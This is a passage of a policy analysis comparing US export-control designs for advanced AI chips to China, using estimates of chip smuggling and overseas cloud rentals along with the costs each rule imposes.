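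The table also doesn't show how many licenses BIS will grant. If the Shanghai company applied for H200s instead of B200s, BIS would review its application case by case, as it has done for such applications since January 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the change to case-by-case review could permit exports of up to one million chips. That is more than most estimates of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

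### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Researchers usually measure smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The most detailed estimate is from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. It excludes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

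Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. For one, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations say went missing or were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling nobody had noticed. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. As a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that half of those chips reached China and that investigators had noticed a quarter of all smuggling:

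282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

This is close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI got from its full model. But the estimate would be 1.4 million if investigators had noticed only 10 percent of the smuggling, and 176,000 if they had noticed 80 percent. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible. It based its middle figure of 25 percent partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

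In its other method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers inside China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for smuggling that bypasses the dealers, which brought the total to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method because indictments contain specific quantities.

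Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) says the true number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

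This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about dealers. A single new case can also change the results a lot. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced charges against employees of the American server maker Supermicro.

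Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap well, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and importers there have little reason to hide them. But two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, China may list a server as Malaysian because a factory in Penang built it, even if Malaysia recorded the sale as an export to Singapore.

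C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only transactions it could find in documents. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year, many of them for institutions with defense industry ties. These totals are far smaller than the modeled estimates, and C4ADS considers them almost certainly too low.

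The routes are more informative than the totals. Vietnam was already in Country Group D:1, so most direct sales of advanced chips there have needed a license since November 2023. That requirement did not cover India, which is also not among the five countries BIS added in 2026. Tighter rules in Malaysia could therefore send more of the trade through India, unless the Commerce Secretary adds India too.

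### Would another design have stopped the smuggling?

The smuggling estimates cannot show which rules worked best. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, the amount tripled, because smugglers had switched to newer chips. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from freely selling the H20 in China, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. A month later BIS decided not to enforce the worldwide license, but this made little difference to an ordinary dealer in Malaysia, who had not needed a license before the announcement either.

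Prosecutions give a better idea of how particular schemes would have fared. In the largest, the Justice Department accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought.

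If that company had no Chinese parent and was in a country such as Malaysia, its orders needed no license under the 2023 rule. The government therefore has to prove that the people involved knew where the servers were going. Under the current rule, shipping to any of the five listed countries without a license would itself be a violation, and the license application would have let BIS ask where the company planned to put the servers.

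The AI Diffusion Rule would also have made the scheme difficult. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the default three-year allocation for a middle-group country. To get that many in one year under the low-volume exception, the smugglers would have needed more than 80 apparently unrelated companies. That might have been possible, but investigators would have had many more bank accounts, certificates and addresses to check.

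Other cases are much smaller. One American case ended in a plea agreement over 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, and others involve 400 to about 1,600 chips. Singapore has prosecuted people for fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Its prosecutors needed to show that the buyers had lied to suppliers about who would use the goods, but not that anyone had breached US export rules.

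The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of total smuggling. The Supermicro case and the suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Huang scandal, account for about 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The Megaspeed figure comes from the difference between the roughly 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

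Inspections can fail too. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to check on site that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI still counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled. A requirement that relies on site inspections has to allow for someone moving the chips afterward.

### How much computing do Chinese companies rent?

Chinese companies probably get more computing from rented chips than from smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, allowed for unreported ones, and calculated the total many thousands of times using random values from those ranges. The largest source of uncertainty was a data center in Johor that Oracle built for ByteDance.

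In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) uses reported deals to estimate that Chinese companies rent a minimum of about 670,000 H100-equivalents. King's maximum is 9 million, calculated by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracting chips that are not available to rent, such as those reserved for American AI labs. The maximum is unrealistic because it assumes Chinese companies rent every available chip. King thinks the true figure is probably near the minimum.

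The two estimates overlap partly because they rely on the same news reports. ChinaTalk calls the number for rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". Cloud companies know who their customers are but generally do not publish how much each one uses.

| Estimate | What it measures | Middle or likely figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
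| ChinaTalk | Computing smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Computing smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Computing rented | 1 million H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Computing rented | About 670,000 H100-equivalents | 670,000 to 9 million |

ChinaTalk puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting rented, smuggled, legally imported and Chinese-made chips. Slightly more than half of that total was rented or smuggled. A separate ChinaTalk analysis reached nearly the same total by working backward from what Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models, though its author admits that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

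Individual deals show how the rules would apply. According to Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), the Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud.

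If all of these chips have roughly a B200's computing power, INF Tech's rental is about 7 times the current threshold of 12 million TPP, Tencent's is 45 times and ByteDance's is 108 times. All three rentals were generally legal when the companies arranged them, but all would need a license today unless the chips ran only commercial recommender systems.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated these transactions less consistently. A Japanese company could have bought the 15,000 chips under the exception for allies and rented them to Tencent for anything except training the most advanced models. Aolani's 36,000 chips would have exceeded Malaysia's default allocation, but if BIS had given the company national validated end-user status, it could have had all of them by the end of 2025. The rule limited large data centers more than it limited Chinese customers.

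The delay between China and a rented data center doesn't seem to rule out large training runs when the chips are all at one site. The chips mostly exchange data with each other during training, so a slow connection to China matters much less. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large runs because of this delay, but Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest models.

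### What the controls have kept from China

Smuggling and renting show gaps in the controls, but not how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. King writes that the controls on sales appear to be working on the whole, because China is projected to own less than 5 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026. The difficulty of making advanced chips in China and Beijing's own limits on imports also contribute to that gap.

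Even if the controls caused most of the gap, it would be hard to credit one design over another. All five designs required a license for B200s going to Shanghai, and that shared requirement probably accounted for much of the controls' effect.

Technical limits may have mattered as much as geography. The October 2022 rule covered only chips with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies bought about 237,500 of them in a year, or 155,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a third of what ChinaTalk thinks smugglers brought in through the end of 2025. A worldwide license requirement with the same technical limits would not have stopped those sales.

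After BIS changed the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 and sold about 1.5 million of them in China. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure understates their value because the H20 has fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

### What have the rules cost?

The burden of each design is even harder to compare than its benefits. Most license applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how long a typical AI chip application took under each design. In fiscal 2023 the agency handled about 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds, taking an average of 38 days for each, according to figures Reuters cited in August 2025. By then thousands of applications were stuck, and an official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years.

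Licenses for large AI chip orders have taken much longer than 38 days. Nvidia's H200 applications for China took more than half a year, and Gulf companies waited about six months after the May 2025 announcements for their licenses. But these sales were unusually political. A Malaysian university that wants 64 chips might get an answer much faster, or might wait behind applications that ministers are pressing for.

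BIS has limited staff to do this work. Its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms, even as it took on new controls after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to CNAS (2025). Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that checking hardware exports already strains the agency. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia.

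The shortage affects some designs more than others. Enforcing the October 2022 rule mostly means checking where a shipment is going. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added quotas for more than 100 countries, certificates from buyers and reports from validated data centers. The current rule requires BIS to assess the customers of data centers around the world, and to do so for existing ones by February 17, 2027.

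#### Lost and delayed sales

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge in April 2025 is the best-documented loss, but it came from a letter about sales to China, which the controls were meant to prevent. A better measure of a design's cost would be delayed or lost sales to buyers who posed no threat, but nobody has published that figure.

The current rule puts a large rental business at risk. At $2 per H100 per hour, the 1 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would rent for about $18 billion a year. The actual loss should be much smaller, because large customers pay less, BIS may approve some licenses, and part of the computing is in the United States, where the new rule doesn't apply.

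Existing contracts make the change more disruptive. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's future computing under contracts lasting five to seven years. A data center operator may have used such a contract to get a loan, and now has 90 days to get a license to keep serving the customer.

#### Reactions from friendly countries

The AI Diffusion Rule drew the widest complaints from US partners because it set limits on many of them. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS dropped it amid protests from allies as well as companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, had predicted in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that the rule would make illegal reexports much harder and hurt companies with large data center plans in Malaysia, India, Brazil and the Middle East.

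The current rule does not restrict most partners, and the strongest objections so far have come from Brazil and Malaysia. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead foreign data centers to choose Chinese chips, though China currently has few to export.

### Judging the designs

| Rules | Coverage | Ease of checking | Burden on harmless trade | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
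| October 2022 | Chips going to China | Easy, from the destination | Low outside China | Very easy through a foreign subsidiary |
| November 2023 | Adds Chinese companies abroad and more than 40 other countries | Harder, because sellers must trace owners | Moderate in those countries, low elsewhere | Easy by renting, or through a dealer in Malaysia |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips everywhere, and closed model weights | Hard, with many quotas and reports | High for large buyers outside the 18 allies, low for small ones | Harder for smugglers, but many rentals allowed |
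| May 2025 to November 2026 | Close to 2023, with a disputed gap | Hard while sellers were unsure what applied | Low in most countries | Easy, as in 2023 |
| Since November 2026 | Adds five countries and large rentals abroad | Hard, because sellers must know a data center's customers | High for non-American buyers in the five countries, low in most others | Harder, but customers can split rentals or use US data centers |

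The November 2023 rule was better than the October 2022 rule because it closed an obvious route through foreign subsidiaries and covered the A800 and H800. The extra licenses in places such as Kazakhstan were a burden, but BIS presumed approval for most buyers there.

The arrangement between May 2025 and November 2026 had nearly the same coverage as the 2023 rule but was worse in at least one respect, because it left sellers unsure about Chinese subsidiaries for a year. Companies avoided the AI Diffusion Rule's limits during that time, but BIS could have given them the same relief by formally restoring the 2023 rule.

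Comparing the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule with the current rule is much harder. The Diffusion Rule is better against smuggling, because a dealer could not escape it by moving to India. The current rule is stronger against ordinary Chinese rentals and easier on buyers in Poland or Switzerland. Only the Diffusion Rule directly addressed the theft of model weights, though BIS could restore that part without the country limits.

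Neither design has been tested long enough to settle the question. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and data centers would not have had to meet its basic security requirements until January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The current rule had been in force for 16 days by December 5. Existing data centers could still serve their Chinese customers while they applied for licenses, so even a perfectly effective rule would have had little visible effect by then.

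Chinese companies' ability to rent computing inside the United States could be the current rule's biggest weakness. King estimates that cloud companies with US headquarters hold about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing, much of it in American data centers. Replacing all the computing ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent would take about 11 percent of the 9 million H100-equivalents King considers available. Some Chinese companies might hesitate to rent there because US intelligence agencies can more easily collect information from American cloud providers. Tan sees this easier collection as a possible benefit of allowing such rentals, though its value is unknown outside the government.

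License applications should give BIS its first detailed records of large Chinese rentals abroad. The applications will not cover customers who stay below 12 million TPP or rent in the United States. If rentals in Malaysia fall sharply in 2027, BIS will need information from American cloud companies to tell whether Chinese developers have less computing power or have moved their work to data centers in Virginia.
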